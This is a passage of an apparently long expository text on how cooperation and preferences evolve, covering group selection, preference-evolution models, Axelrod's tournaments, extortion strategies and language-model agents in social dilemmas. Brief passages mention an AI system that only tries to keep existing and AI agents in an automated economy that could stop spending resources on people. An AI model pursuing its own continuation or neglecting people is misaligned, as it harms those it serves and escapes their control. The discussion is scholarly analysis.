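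Transitions take two main forms, depending on whether the parts are relatives. The cells of an animal descend from one fertilized egg, so a skin cell that never reproduces still helps pass on copies of its genes in the eggs or sperm. The main task in such cases is to organize the growth and reproduction of the whole. When unrelated partners merge, as microbes did to form the first complex cells, their interests have to align and they need a way to pass into the next generation together. Mitochondria descend from one of those microbes, and offspring usually inherit them only from the mother. This limits competition between different mitochondrial lineages inside a cell.

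Honeybees show that conflict can persist even in a highly integrated society. Workers can lay unfertilized eggs, which would become males, but Francis Ratnieks and Kirk Visscher reported in 1989 that other workers remove most of these eggs. Kin selection explains why workers do this. A queen mates with many males, so most workers are half-sisters, and a worker is related by 1/4 to the queen's sons but only by 1/8 to a half-sister's sons. Workers that remove each other's eggs therefore favour their closer relatives, and the removal means that workers gain little from laying.

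Cheats can even become part of the new individual. In experiments with bacteria by Rainey and others, mutant cells that exploited simple groups could, in the right conditions, found new groups, serving much as eggs or sperm do in an animal. Rainey contrasts these mutants with transmissible cancers such as the dog tumour, which remain harmful to their hosts. Rainey also discusses whether people and AI systems could form a new individual.

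### The limits of cooperation between groups

The between-group term in the Price equation depends on differences in how well groups do, and a group can widen the difference by helping its own members or by harming its rivals. Suppose group A in the worked example raids group B, so that each member of A gains half an offspring and each member of B loses half. The two groups still have 2,200 offspring in total, but the altruists' overall share rises to 51.5% instead of 50.2%, because most of the raiders are altruists.

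The altruists' share would rise slightly more, to 51.6%, if group A gained nothing but prevented each member of B from having one offspring, even though the total would fall to 2,100. These figures leave out losses among the raiders, which would reduce the advantage. The same raid by group B would have reduced the altruists' share. But where altruists are better at acting together against other groups, selection between groups can make individuals kinder within their own group and more dangerous to outsiders.

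Cooperation can extend to former competitors when they join a larger group, as happened when independent cells became parts of one body. But selection between groups requires competing groups. If a single group included the whole population, the between-group covariance in the Price equation would be zero, and only selection within the group would remain. Something else would then have to protect cooperation, such as rules that remove the advantage of cheating.

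## Mathematical theory: which preferences survive selection

In the models of cooperation described so far, selection acts on behaviour. A cooperator gives up c because the model defines it that way, and the cooperator's wants are not part of the model. Such models can't show whether selection favours agents who want resources, company or stamps. Since the early 1990s, economists have studied models in which agents act on their preferences and selection changes which preferences are common.

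### The indirect evolutionary approach

The economists Werner Güth and Menahem Yaari pioneered the method in 1992, and Güth later named it the indirect evolutionary approach. Every agent has a utility function, which represents what it wants, and receives a material payoff, such as food or money, which determines how fast its type multiplies. The two can differ. The model repeats four steps:

1. Agents meet in pairs and play a game.
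2. Each agent chooses the action that best serves its utility function, given what it expects the other to do.
3. The two actions together give each agent a material payoff.
4. Types with higher average material payoffs become more common.

*Preference Evolution under Partner Choice* (2023) states a further assumption of the approach, that behaviour settles down before the mix of types changes appreciably.

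One might expect selection to favor *homo oeconomicus*, economists' name for an agent that wants only its own material payoff, since it alone aims directly at what makes a type multiply. It is the closest thing in these models to Berglas's AI system that has lost interest in paperclips and only tries to keep existing. In the 1950s, Armen Alchian and Milton Friedman argued similarly that companies that don't maximize profit will lose out to more profitable rivals.

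The weakness of this argument is that other agents may respond to what an agent wants. Thomas Schelling pointed out in 1960 that a commitment to act against one's own interests can be an advantage. For example, if thieves know that a shopkeeper will chase them at any risk to himself, they may never steal from him, and he won't have to take that risk.

### When agents can see each other's preferences

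*The dynamic evolution of preferences* (Heifetz, Shannon and Spiegel, 2007) illustrates this with a game in which two partners each choose how much effort to put into a joint project. A partner who puts in x while the other puts in y receives a material payoff of x(3 + 0.5y − x), so each partner's effort makes the other's more productive. Two selfish partners each put in 2 and earn 4.

Now suppose a few altruists appear. When they compare outcomes, they add one third of their partner's payoff to their own. Everyone can see who is an altruist.

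| Player | Partner | Player's effort | Player's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish | Selfish | 2 | 4 |
| Altruist | Selfish | 2.18 | 4.02 |
| Selfish | Altruist | 2.05 | 4.18 |
| Altruist | Altruist | 2.25 | 4.22 |

The first altruists earn 4.02, slightly more than the 4 that selfish players earn with each other. An altruist works harder than is best for its own payoff, which would reduce that payoff to 3.97 if its partner's effort stayed the same. But the partner knows that the altruist will work hard, which makes it worthwhile for the partner to work harder too, and this raises the altruist's payoff by 0.05. The selfish partner earns even more, 4.18, but few selfish players meet an altruist while altruists are rare. Once altruists are common, they earn 4.22 and a lone selfish player earns 4.18.

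If agents can differ only in how much they care about their partner's payoff, one third is the only evolutionarily stable weight in this game. If effort by one partner harms the other, as when two companies flood the same market, selection favours spite instead. With a payoff of x(3 − 0.5y − x), the stable type maximises its own payoff minus a fifth of its rival's. Spiteful companies produce more, and a selfish rival that anticipates this produces less. But when everyone is spiteful, each earns 1.41, compared with 1.44 if everyone were selfish. Heifetz and colleagues proved that, when interactions are somewhat weaker than these, a population containing every degree of altruism and spite will end up at the stable degree.

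The same economists found in *What to maximize if you must* (2007) that some degree of distortion benefits a player in almost every game and for almost every kind of distortion. A small departure from the best action reduces an agent's payoff very little, and the agent can gain more than it loses from the resulting change in other agents' behaviour. This reasoning applies only to actions that can vary by small amounts, such as effort or price. In the donation game, an agent that gives its partner's payoff a weight of only 0.1 defects as a selfish agent does, so other agents have no reason to treat it differently.

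### The secret handshake

Altruists who earn 4.22 would earn 4.5 if both partners put in 3. In 2007 Eddie Dekel, Jeffrey Ely and Okan Yilankaya showed that this shortfall leaves them open to invasion if a wider range of preferences can arise. In their model, agents can have any utility function and can see each other's. A population can then be stable only if its members play efficiently, meaning that no other way of playing would give both members of a pair more.

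The donation game shows why. In a population of defectors, everyone earns 0. Suppose a few newcomers are indifferent between all outcomes of the game. They may defect against the residents and cooperate with each other. They then earn 0 against residents, as the residents do, and 2 with each other, so selection favours them. Biologists and economists call this strategy the secret handshake.

DiGiovanni, Macé and Clifton object in *Evolutionary Stability of Other-Regarding Preferences Under Complexity Costs* that the trick requires an agent to recognize its partner and choose between two ways of playing. If that takes mental effort that reduces fitness, the newcomers do slightly worse than residents who always play the same action, and they can't invade while they are rare.

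The same three researchers question whether agents would respond to each other's preferences at all. A selfish company that knows its rival is spiteful cuts its output and earns 1.40 instead of 1.44. It might do better to ignore the rival's preferences and stick to a fixed output. In their model of a single game, if working out the best response carries even a tiny penalty, the only stable strategy is a fixed rule of playing as two selfish agents would play against each other.

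An agent that faces many different games would need many fixed rules, though, while a single utility function can guide it in all of them. DiGiovanni and colleagues simulated populations of ten agents that played two versions of the effort game. When each additional rule reduced fitness enough, agents with altruistic or spiteful preferences usually took over. When half the games rewarded joint effort and half were equally strong rivalries, the survivors were altruists. When a tenth of the games were intense rivalries and the rest rewarded joint effort only weakly, the survivors were about as spiteful as when rivalries were much more common.

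### When preferences are hidden

A hidden preference can't influence anyone else's behaviour. In the effort game, an altruist whose partners mistake it for a selfish player earns 3.97 while the others earn 4, so selection removes the altruist. Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya showed that when preferences are hidden and agents meet at random, a stable population must play an equilibrium of the material game, as selfish agents would. Efe Ok and Fernando Vega-Redondo had reached a similar conclusion in 2001.

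Agents might also see each other's preferences only some of the time. Heifetz and colleagues worked out an example with companies that misjudge the market. In the rivalry game, a company that overestimates the 3 in the payoff formula produces more than it should, and rivals who know this produce less. Selection therefore favours some optimism, and the amount depends on how often companies can see each other's bias.

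| Share of meetings in which bias is visible | Stable overestimate |
|---|---|
| 100% | 5.3% |
| 50% | 2.6% |
| 10% | 0.5% |
| 0% | 0% |

The bias disappears only if other agents can never see it, but with 10% visibility it would be too small to notice easily. So agents that are accurate and selfish don't win outright in this model, but the winners may differ from them very little.

The secret handshake is more sensitive to how agents observe one another's preferences. Dekel and his coauthors found that even a very rare chance of seeing another agent's preferences clearly can upset an equilibrium. In the donation game, newcomers who cooperate only when they recognize one another never help a defector, so any chance of recognition gives them an advantage. Pardo (2017), in *A note on “Evolution of Preferences”*, showed that the quality of the signal also matters. If the signal carries almost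 no information, every strict equilibrium (one in which a player who changed its action would do worse) is stable, however often agents see the signal. Newcomers who act on a poor signal sometimes help defectors by mistake, and while newcomers are rare, nearly everyone they meet is a defector.

### *Homo moralis*

Hidden preferences need not lead back to selfishness if agents meet their own type more often than they would by chance. In *Homo Moralis*, Alger and Weibull (2013) studied a population where preferences are hidden but matching may be assortative in this way. They found that selection favours a particular mixture of self-interest and morality.

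Let π(x, y) be an agent's material payoff when it plays x and its partner plays y. An agent of the type *homo moralis* maximizes

(1 − k) × π(x, y) + k × π(x, x)

The first part is the agent's actual payoff. The second is what it would earn if its partner acted the same way. The number k, between 0 and 1, is the degree of morality. At k = 0 the agent is *homo oeconomicus*. At k = 1 it does what would be best if everyone did it, and Alger and Weibull call it *homo kantiensis*. The name refers to the philosopher Immanuel Kant, who held that people should act only on principles they could want everyone to follow.

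In the donation game with b = 3 and c = 1, giving reduces the agent's actual payoff by 1, but each player earns 2 more if both give than if neither does. Giving therefore changes the agent's utility by

(1 − k) × (−1) + k × 2 = 3k − 1

The agent gives if k is above 1/3. With other numbers the change is kb − c, so it gives when k > c/b.

Alger and Weibull's main result is that the stable k equals the amount of assortment, r. Suppose that everyone plays x and a few newcomers play z. The newcomers meet each other with probability r and residents otherwise, so they earn on average

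(1 − r) × π(z, x) + r × π(z, z)

This is what *homo moralis* maximizes when k = r. Residents with that degree of morality already play the action that would be best for newcomers, so newcomers can at most do equally well. In the donation game, the stable type follows Hamilton's rule and gives when r > c/b, so it gives to siblings but not to cousins.

The proof assumes a very large population, symmetric two-player games, and matching that doesn't depend on anyone's choices. It also assumes that *homo moralis* has a single best response to the residents' behaviour, and it establishes stability only against newcomers who act differently from the residents. By the second part of the theorem, some newcomer can invade a type that always settles on one way of playing if *homo moralis* with k = r wouldn't play that way. This part assumes that for every action there is a possible type that always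 takes it.

In the effort game, selfish partners each put in 2. With an assortment of 0.5, *homo moralis* puts in 2.4 and earns 4.32 with its own type, while a selfish newcomer earns 4.23. In some games morality leads to partial cooperation. Alger and Weibull describe a Prisoner's Dilemma with T = 7, R = 5, P = 3 and S = 2, in which *homo moralis* never cooperates if k is 1/4 or less and always does if k is at least 2/3. Between those values it cooperates some of the time, for example two times in three at k = 0.5.

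*Homo moralis* differs from an altruist because its partner's payoff doesn't enter its utility function. Suppose two friends can meet at a good café, where each gets 2, or at a poor one, where each gets 1. They get nothing if they go to different places. If everyone else goes to the poor café, an altruist goes there too, because going to the good one alone would help nobody. *Homo moralis* goes to the good café if k is above 1/2, even though its friend may be at the other one. Selection favours this choice if r is above 1/2, because newcomers who go to the good café earn 2r on average while the residents earn 1.

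### How much the models say about goals

The effort game has a different outcome under each set of assumptions.

| Preferences and matching | Stable behaviour | Payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden, random matching | Effort of 2, as if selfish | 4 |
| Visible, random matching, agents differ only in altruism or spite | Effort of 2.25 | 4.22 |
| Hidden, assortment of 0.5 | Effort of 2.4 | 4.32 |
| Visible, random matching, any preferences possible | Efficient play, an effort of 3 | 4.5 |

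Selection can therefore favour final goals other than an agent's own payoff, and which ones it favours depends on what agents can see and whom they meet. *Evolutionary instability of selfish learning in repeated games* (2021) also describes two main ways social preferences can become stable, one of which requires players to know each other's preferences. This is evidence against the claim that competition makes every surviving agent value only its own resources.

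But these results are more informative about behaviour than about goals. In the donation game with an assortment of 0.5, agents with k = 0.4 and k = 1 both give, and so does an agent that simply enjoys giving. They all earn the same payoff, so selection doesn't favour any of them over the others. Alger and Weibull accept that if enough kinds of preference are possible, no type is strictly stable, because another type can always act the same way for different reasons. If preferences are hidden, matching is random and agents play only donation games, then a selfish agent, a spiteful agent and an agent that thinks giving is bad luck would all defect and survive.

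This ambiguity shrinks as agents face more kinds of game, because fewer utility functions lead to the right behaviour in all of them. For example, an agent that enjoys giving would give even when the recipient gained less than the giver lost, whereas *homo moralis* wouldn't. But a stamp collector that understood its situation could still copy *homo moralis* to get stamps, so long as it could put off buying them.

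### Which traders markets select

Agents with different preferences also compete in financial markets, where wealth takes the place of offspring. According to the market selection hypothesis, traders with mistaken beliefs lose money to those with accurate ones until only the accurate traders affect prices. The economists Lawrence Blume and David Easley found in *If You're So Smart, Why Aren't You Rich?* (2006) that the hypothesis holds under certain conditions, but that patience matters as well as accuracy.

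In the simplest case, traders bet on the same kind of uncertain event in every period. A trader's long-run success depends on the natural logarithm of its discount factor, which is how much it values consumption in the next period relative to the same consumption now, minus a penalty for mistaken beliefs. If the true probability of an event is q and a trader believes it is p, the penalty is

q × ln(q/p) + (1 − q) × ln((1 − q)/(1 − p))

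Suppose that traders bet on a fair coin. An accurate trader with a discount factor of 0.95 scores ln 0.95, or −0.0513. Another trader thinks that heads comes up 60% of the time, which lowers its score by 0.0204, but it has a discount factor of 0.98. Its score is ln 0.98 − 0.0204, or −0.0406. The mistaken trader eventually ends up with almost everything, because it saves enough to make up for its bad bets. If both were equally patient, the accurate trader would end up with almost everything instead.

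This result requires traders to be able to bet on every relevant event at market prices. Total wealth also must not grow without limit or shrink to nothing. Under these conditions, a trader's attitude to risk doesn't affect whether it survives. If some bets aren't available, the result can fail. For example, traders who expect unrealistically high returns may take over because they save more than accurate traders do.

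Each of Blume and Easley's traders is also too small to influence prices. Albert Kyle and Albert Wang studied two large traders who respond to each other, and found that overconfidence can be an advantage. An overconfident trader trades aggressively, which leads a rival who knows this to hold back, as a company does when it faces an optimistic competitor. Heifetz and colleagues write that their method would extend this result to show how a population of traders becomes overconfident.

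Selection favours patience, as it did among the stamp collectors who waited 500 periods, but neither model implies that traders will come to want money for its own sake. In Blume and Easley's model, a trader who saves to buy stamps does as well as one who saves to buy wine if they have the same discount factor and the same beliefs.

### Concealing and rewriting preferences

Visible altruism helps an agent only if others believe it is real. An agent that looked like a cooperator and then defected would receive the benefit without making the sacrifice. *Coevolution of deception and preferences* (2020) calls such agents mimics and points out that many results in this field are vulnerable to them. In its model, the abilities to deceive and to detect deception evolve together with preferences. According to DiGiovanni and colleagues, which strategies are stable in that model depends on how much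 fitness agents lose by maintaining these abilities.

If anyone could claim to be an altruist without any disadvantage to themselves, others would ignore the claim, and behaviour would return to an equilibrium of the material game. Honest signals may survive if faking them puts the faker at a disadvantage. The economist Robert Frank suggested blushing as an example. Someone who could control the reflex might lie more successfully, but if this control slowed their other automatic reactions, they would also be slower to escape from predators.

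A similar problem arises if agents can rewrite their preferences, which these models assume are fixed for life. If an altruist could become selfish just before choosing its effort, its partner would have no reason to work harder, and the advantage of altruism would disappear. If a selfish agent could instead change its preferences permanently and prove that it had done so, it might choose to become an altruist, as in Bostrom's example of an agent that makes keeping promises a final goal. Programs that can read each other's code might be able to provide such proof.

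The models also leave out planning for the future of one's own type. Their agents care about the outcome of a single interaction, not about what their descendants will want, so none of them tries to protect its goals from change. Most of the models also take as given who interacts with whom. *Preference Evolution under Partner Choice* lets agents choose their partners, and finds that types which prefer their own kind and play efficiently with them can prevail even when preferences are hidden. Outsiders gain nothing from this cooperation, as in the models of group selection.

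### Applications to AI systems

A few recent papers apply these ideas to AI agents. *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025) trained language models to follow utility functions from economics, using synthetic examples based on games such as the Prisoner's Dilemma. Without this training, the models tended either to cooperate too readily and ignore incentives, or to act selfishly without regard to morality. Training brought their behavior closer to the intended preferences. Designers can therefore give a model something like the preferences in these theories, but the paper doesn't test whether such preferences would survive competition. *Alignment by Socialization* (2026) adds selection on how much weight agents give to each of several objectives.

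*Interactive Alignment* (2026) examines which preferences would keep AI agents looking after people. It models an economy in which AI agents do all the productive work and make most decisions about resources. People write the agents' initial constitutions, the principles that guide their choices, but natural selection can then change these constitutions. The paper represents each constitution by a few numbers that describe an agent's social preferences when it trades or expands, and uses evolutionary stability to predict which constitutions will last.

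In such an economy, an agent that stopped spending resources on people could grow faster, like Berglas's system without paperclips. Trade between agents doesn't prevent this, because agents can be reliable partners to each other and still neglect people. The paper compares agents with human groups, in which people sometimes punish selfish members even when they lose by it themselves. If agents refused to trade with those that neglected people, neglect would no longer be an advantage. But an agent that refuses a profitable trade loses the profit, so, as with Kropotkin's ants and sparrows, those that left the punishing to others would do better.

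## Computer tournaments and simulated evolution

The condition w > c/b protects Tit for Tat against only one rival, a player who always defects. A repeated game allows many other strategies, and it is hard to work out on paper how a contest among dozens of them would end. In *The Evolution of Cooperation*, the political scientist Axelrod (1984) described two tournaments in which computer programs played the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma against each other.

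### Axelrod's two tournaments

For the first tournament, Axelrod invited game theorists to submit programs and received fourteen. Each program played all the others, a copy of itself, and a program that chose at random. Each match lasted 200 rounds. In each round, the players earned 3 points each if both cooperated and 1 each if both defected. If only one defected, the defector earned 5 and the cooperator 0. Two programs that always cooperated would earn 600 points each per match.

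Tit for Tat, which the psychologist Anatol Rapoport submitted, was the simplest entry and won with an average of 504 points. The top eight programs were all "nice", Axelrod's word for programs that never defect first, except perhaps in the last few rounds. Each averaged at least 472 points, while the best of the other programs averaged 401. Nice programs did well mainly because they earned about 600 points from each other.

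The order of the nice programs depended largely on two weaker programs. One, by Leslie Downing, estimated how its partner reacted to its moves and defected if the partner seemed not to react. It started by assuming partners wouldn't react, so it always defected in the first two rounds. Tit for Tat's replies soon led it to cooperate, and Tit for Tat earned 597 points from the match. Six of the other nice programs earned between 158 and 309 against Downing's program.

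Another entry, Joss, played like Tit for Tat but defected one time in ten after its partner had cooperated. In one match with Tit for Tat, Joss first defected unprovoked in round 6. Tit for Tat defected in round 7, Joss defected in round 8, and the two kept alternating. After Joss's second unprovoked defection, in round 25, both programs defected in every round. Joss won by 241 points to 236, but each program earned less than half of the 600 points it would have earned if both had always cooperated.

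The second tournament attracted 62 entries from six countries, mostly by computer hobbyists, and Axelrod again added a program that chose its moves at random. Entrants had read his analysis of the first tournament. Matches lasted between 63 and 308 rounds, with an average of 151, and the programs had no information about when a match would end. Tit for Tat won again, with 434.7 points to the runner-up's 433.9.

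A more forgiving program, Tit for Two Tats, defects only after two defections in a row. Axelrod calculated that it would have won the first tournament, but when John Maynard Smith entered it in the second, it came 24th. One of its opponents, Tester, defected in the first round. If its partner retaliated, Tester switched to Tit for Tat. Otherwise it soon began to defect in every other round, which Tit for Two Tats never punished.

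Axelrod attributed Tit for Tat's success to being nice, retaliating at once, forgiving after one retaliation, and being easy for other programs to recognize. It never earned more than its partner in a match, but it rarely did badly.

### From a tournament to a changing population

Axelrod then simulated what would happen if successful programs became more common. In each generation, he multiplied each program's numbers by its average score against the current population, much as the replicator equation does. After 50 generations, the programs that had finished in the bottom third had almost disappeared. Tit for Tat led throughout, and after 1,000 generations it was still growing faster than any other program.

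Paul Harrington's program, which had finished eighth, was the only one in the top fifteen that was not nice. It spread for about 200 generations by exploiting weaker programs. As those became scarce, its score fell, and by generation 1,000 it had died out. A strategy that does well by exploiting others can thus eliminate the programs it depends on, although this simulation introduced no new programs for it to exploit.

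In 1981 Axelrod and William Hamilton applied these ideas to biology. They argued that reciprocity doesn't require intelligence, because even bacteria can respond to what their neighbours do. One of their examples was the fig tree, which depends on wasps for pollination. If a wasp lays eggs in most of a fig's flowers and pollinates too few, the tree may drop the fig, killing the wasp's offspring.

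They also suggested that kinship could help reciprocity get started among defectors. With Axelrod's payoffs, if w is at least 2/3 and Tit for Tat is already common, no single newcomer can earn more than the residents. But a strategy could pass Axelrod's test of stability even if newcomers earned as much as the residents.

As with the folk theorem, agents with very different final goals could all have reason to cooperate in this way, so the tournaments don't show which goals would spread.

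### How far the result depended on the entrants

Rapoport, Seale and Colman (2015), in *Is Tit-for-Tat the Answer?*, recalculated the first tournament under different rules. They divided the fifteen programs into three groups of five, and the group winners met in a final. Across all 756,756 ways of forming the groups, Tit for Tat won only 11% of the time. The original runner-up won 30%, and a program by William Stein and Amnon Rapoport (the same Rapoport who co-wrote the new analysis) won 25%. When only the eight nice programs played each other, Tit for Tat tied for last place, since it no longer gained from playing weaker programs.

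The second tournament has been easier to repeat because most of its original code survives. Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*, ran it 25,000 times with different random numbers. Tit for Tat won about 63% of these reruns, and a program by Otto Borufsen, which had finished third in the original, won another 31%. Borufsen's program resembles Tit for Tat but can break out of a series of retaliations, and it stops cooperating with partners that seem to choose at random or defect too often.

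Tit for Tat still won most of the time when Knight and colleagues added as many as four programs from a modern library. The original field favored Tit for Tat because many entrants knew it had won before and designed their programs to cooperate with it. On average, programs cooperated in 75% of rounds.

When they added all 209 programs from the library, Borufsen's program did best of the original entries but came only 16th. Most of the leaders had been trained by computer rather than designed by people. They cooperated with each other and exploited weaker opponents. Harper, Knight and colleagues had trained such strategies against more than 170 opponents in *Reinforcement learning produces dominant strategies for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2017).

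These programs may owe part of their success to the opponents they trained against. In *Properties of winning Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma strategies*, Glynatsi, Knight and Harper (2024) compared 195 strategies in thousands of tournaments and found none that did well in every kind.

### Mistakes and forgiveness

Axelrod's programs always made the move they chose, but animals and people make mistakes. Suppose Ann and Ben both play Tit for Tat and Ann defects by accident. Ben defects in the next round while Ann cooperates, then Ann retaliates while Ben cooperates, and so on. In the donation game with b = 3 and c = 1, each alternates between earning 3 and −1, an average of 1 per round instead of 2.

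Another mistake may restore cooperation or make both players defect. Over a very long game, the pair cooperates a quarter of the time, alternates half the time and defects together a quarter of the time. Each player earns an average of 1 a round. Making mistakes rarer doesn't raise this average, because the players also wait longer for a mistake that restores cooperation. Knight and colleagues reran the second tournament with a 1% chance of each move being reversed. Cooperation fell from 75% to 65%. Borufsen's program came tenth, and Tit for Tat finished below it.

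Players can limit the damage by sometimes forgiving a defection. Generous Tit for Tat always cooperates after its partner has cooperated, and also cooperates with probability q after its partner has defected. If q is 1/3, a single mistake leads to two further defections on average, since (2/3) + (2/3)² + … = 2. But too much forgiveness invites exploitation. In a long donation game, a partner who defects once saves c but reduces its chance of help in the next round from 1 to q, which costs it b(1 − q) on average. Defecting therefore doesn't pay if

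b(1 − q) > c, which gives q < 1 − c/b

With b = 3 and c = 1, the limit is 2/3. With Axelrod's payoffs it is 1/3.

In 1992 Martin Nowak and the mathematician Karl Sigmund tested how strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma would evolve. *Evolution of cooperation in a particular case of the infinitely repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2015) describes a computer experiment of this kind, with 99 random strategies and one close to Tit for Tat. Each strategy had one probability of cooperating after its partner cooperated and another after its partner defected. At first, strategies close to constant defection spread by exploiting cooperative ones. As cooperative strategies became rare, the near-Tit for Tat strategy began to grow, but it later lost to a generous strategy that forgave about a third of defections. The generous strategy could not have started growing among defectors, so it spread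 only after the near-Tit for Tat strategy had reduced their numbers.

In 1993 Nowak and Sigmund studied strategies that could also respond to the player's own last move. The most successful was often win-stay, lose-shift, which repeats its last move after a good payoff and changes it after a bad one. Suppose Ann and Ben both use it, and Ann defects by mistake. She does well and defects again, while Ben does badly and switches to defection. Both then do badly, so both switch back to cooperating.

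Win-stay, lose-shift also exploits players who always cooperate, because after one accidental defection it keeps defecting against them. Unconditional cooperators therefore can't spread among its players as they can among Tit for Tat players. The weakness of win-stay, lose-shift is that it cooperates with a constant defector every other round. With b = 3 and c = 1, the defector averages 1.5 a round and win-stay, lose-shift averages −0.5. It can't invade a population of defectors on its own, but once it is common it earns 2 a round and resists them. In a long game, it resists them only if b is more than 2c.

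### Extortion

In 2012 William Press and Freeman Dyson discovered that one player can fix the relationship between the two players' payoffs, whatever the other does. *Evolutionary Extortion and Mischief* (2013) quotes their description of some of these strategies as enforcing "a unilateral claim to an unfair share of rewards". An extortionate strategy ensures that, over a long game,

own payoff − P = χ × (partner's payoff − P)

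where P is the payoff for mutual defection and χ is greater than 1.

The donation game provides a simple example, because P is 0. Suppose that an extortioner never helps after its partner has refused, and helps 60% of the time after its partner has helped. If the partner helps in a share y of rounds, the extortioner helps in a share 0.6y. Their average payoffs are:

extortioner: 3y − 0.6y = 2.4y

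partner: 3 × 0.6y − y = 0.8y

The extortioner earns three times as much as its partner for any value of y. The partner can change only how much the two earn, and it earns the most, 0.8, by always helping. The extortioner then earns 2.4, more than the 2 each would get from mutual cooperation. *The Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2012) notes that, in general, always cooperating is the best reply to extortion and gives the extortioner more than mutual cooperation would.

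A partner who understands the situation might refuse to help until the extortioner offers better terms. Experiments with people have given conflicting results. According to *Extortion outperforms generosity in iterated Prisoners' Dilemma* (2015), people in an earlier experiment cooperated only half as often with extortionate programs as with generous ones, which made generosity more profitable. The paper suggests that those participants might have had too little opportunity to learn, and reports a new experiment in which extortion was more profitable.

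### Why extortion fails in a population

An extortioner can outscore every partner and still reproduce slowly. The table shows average payoffs per round in a long donation game without mistakes, where the generous player forgives a third of defections.

| Player | Against an extortioner | Against a generous player | Against a constant cooperator |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Extortioner** | 0 | 1.33 | 2.4 |
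| **Generous player** | 0.44 | 2 | 2 |
| **Constant cooperator** | 0.8 | 2 | 2 |

Two extortioners earn nothing from each other, because each responds by helping less often than the other did, until both stop. A lone generous player among extortioners earns 0.44, while they earn 0 from each other, so generosity can invade. A lone extortioner among generous players earns 1.33, three times as much as each partner earns from it, but generous players earn 2 from each other, so selection removes the extortioner.

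Christoph Adami and Arend Hintze similarly found in 2013 that extortionate strategies are not evolutionarily stable and tend to evolve into less coercive ones. Extortioners could survive if they recognized and cooperated with each other, but Adami and Hintze expected other players to evolve ways to defeat this recognition.

Also in 2013, Alexander Stewart and Joshua Plotkin showed that generous strategies can last in all but the smallest populations. Like extortion, generosity can fix the relationship between two players' payoffs, but the generous player accepts the larger loss when cooperation fails. In the example, the amount by which its payoff falls short of 2 is always 7/3 times its partner's shortfall. When Knight and colleagues added the entries from Stewart and Plotkin's earlier tournament to Axelrod's field, a strategy of this kind came first, ahead of Borufsen's program, generous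 Tit for Tat and Tit for Tat.

Extortion can still help a population escape from defection. *The Evolution of Extortion in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Games* (2012) found that extortioners can spread by chance among defectors. In the example, an extortioner never helps a constant defector, so it earns 0 like everyone else. If extortioners become common, cooperators can invade them, as the table shows. The paper also found that extortion does well in very small populations, where earning more than one's partner is a large part of earning more than average. When two separate populations interact, the one that evolves more slowly can also benefit from extortion, because the other adapts to it first.

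### Why populations cycle

Even generous strategies don't dominate forever. Constant cooperators, for example, can build up by chance among Tit for Tat players. At w = 0.9, a constant defector earns 30 over a whole game with a constant cooperator and 3 with a Tit for Tat player, while constant cooperators and Tit for Tat players earn 20 from each other. Defectors can therefore invade once constant cooperators exceed 63% of the population. *Limit Cycles Sparked by Mutation in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2015) points out that selection actively favours constant cooperators if remembering a partner's last move takes some effort.

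A population can move away from defection in a similar way. Among defectors, a player who defects in the first round and then copies its partner's previous move behaves just like the others. If such players become common by chance, they will return the help of a newcomer who starts by cooperating.

Julián García and Matthijs van Veelen proved that every strategy in the repeated game without mistakes has this weakness if another round is likely enough. Each is vulnerable to some series of mutants, in which one mutant spreads by chance and makes it possible for the next to gain an advantage. In their simulations, populations moved back and forth between cooperation and defection. A population may stay in one state much longer than in the other, so the proof doesn't imply that the two are equally common.

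Mistakes make some strategies more secure because they expose hidden differences between strategies. A constant cooperator and a Tit for Tat player, for example, respond differently to an accidental defection. *Five rules for friendly rivalry in direct reciprocity* describes a strategy called CAPRI, which bases each move on the last three rounds, cooperates with its own type and never lets a partner gain a lasting lead. The paper argues that selection favours no newcomer over CAPRI, whatever the population size or the ratio of b to c. This is compatible with García and van Veelen's proof, since newcomers that are no better than the residents can still spread by chance.

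A strategy can also protect itself by recognizing its own type. In *Evolution reinforces cooperation with the emergence of self-recognition mechanisms*, Knight, Harper and colleagues (2018) simulated contests between all pairs of 164 strategies in small populations. Some of the strategies they had trained for these contests used a version of the secret handshake, which offers no benefit to outsiders. These strategies opened with a distinctive series of moves, cooperated with partners that made the same moves, and resisted invasion by others.

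### When the payoffs evolve too

All these models keep the payoffs fixed while strategies change. In Stewart and Plotkin's *The collapse of cooperation in evolving games* (2014), mutations could also change how much players give and how much they lose by giving. Cooperation quickly became common when only strategies evolved. When payoffs evolved too, cooperation rose at first and then collapsed, even though mutual cooperation had become more valuable.

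For example, suppose that b rises from 3 to 6 and c from 1 to 3.5. Two cooperators now earn 2.5 a round instead of 2, so selection among cooperators favours the change. But c/b also rises from 0.33 to 0.58, so if the chance of another round is 0.5, Tit for Tat can resist defectors before the change but not after it. In the simulations, average fitness often fell when defectors took over.

This result depends on costs rising by a larger proportion than benefits. If b had risen to 6 and c only to 1.5, cooperation would have become easier to sustain.

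In *Critical Dynamics in the Evolution of Stochastic Strategies for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Iliopoulos, Hintze and Adami (2010) found that the same kinds of simulated strategies evolved towards cooperation or defection depending on how often mutations occurred, how quickly new players replaced old ones and how much players remembered. A simulation can show that an outcome is possible under stated rules, and repeating it with different rules can show which ones matter. To find out how common those rules are in the world, researchers have to measure how often real agents meet the same partners again, how often they make mistakes and where new strategies come from.

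## Experiments with language models in social dilemmas

People wrote the programs in Axelrod's tournaments, and computers later trained many of the strategies that beat them. Large language models can now play the same games. They learn from vast amounts of text how to respond to text, so a researcher can describe a game in ordinary language and ask for a move or a complete strategy. Most of the experiments use social dilemmas, games like the Prisoner's Dilemma where each player gains by not cooperating but everyone would be better off if all cooperated.

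### A donor game over ten generations

In an early experiment of this kind, Vallinder and Hughes (2024, *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*) gave 10 units each to twelve agents, all using the same model. In every round, half of the agents could give any part of what they held to another agent, who received twice the amount given. No two agents met more than once, which ruled out direct reciprocity. Indirect reciprocity was still possible, because donors could see how much the recipient had given in the previous round, how much the recipient's partner had given in the round before that, and so on for up to three rounds.

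After 12 rounds, the six richest agents survived. Six newcomers read the survivors' strategies and scores, then wrote their own strategies. Vallinder and Hughes repeated this for ten generations and ran the experiment five times with each of three models.

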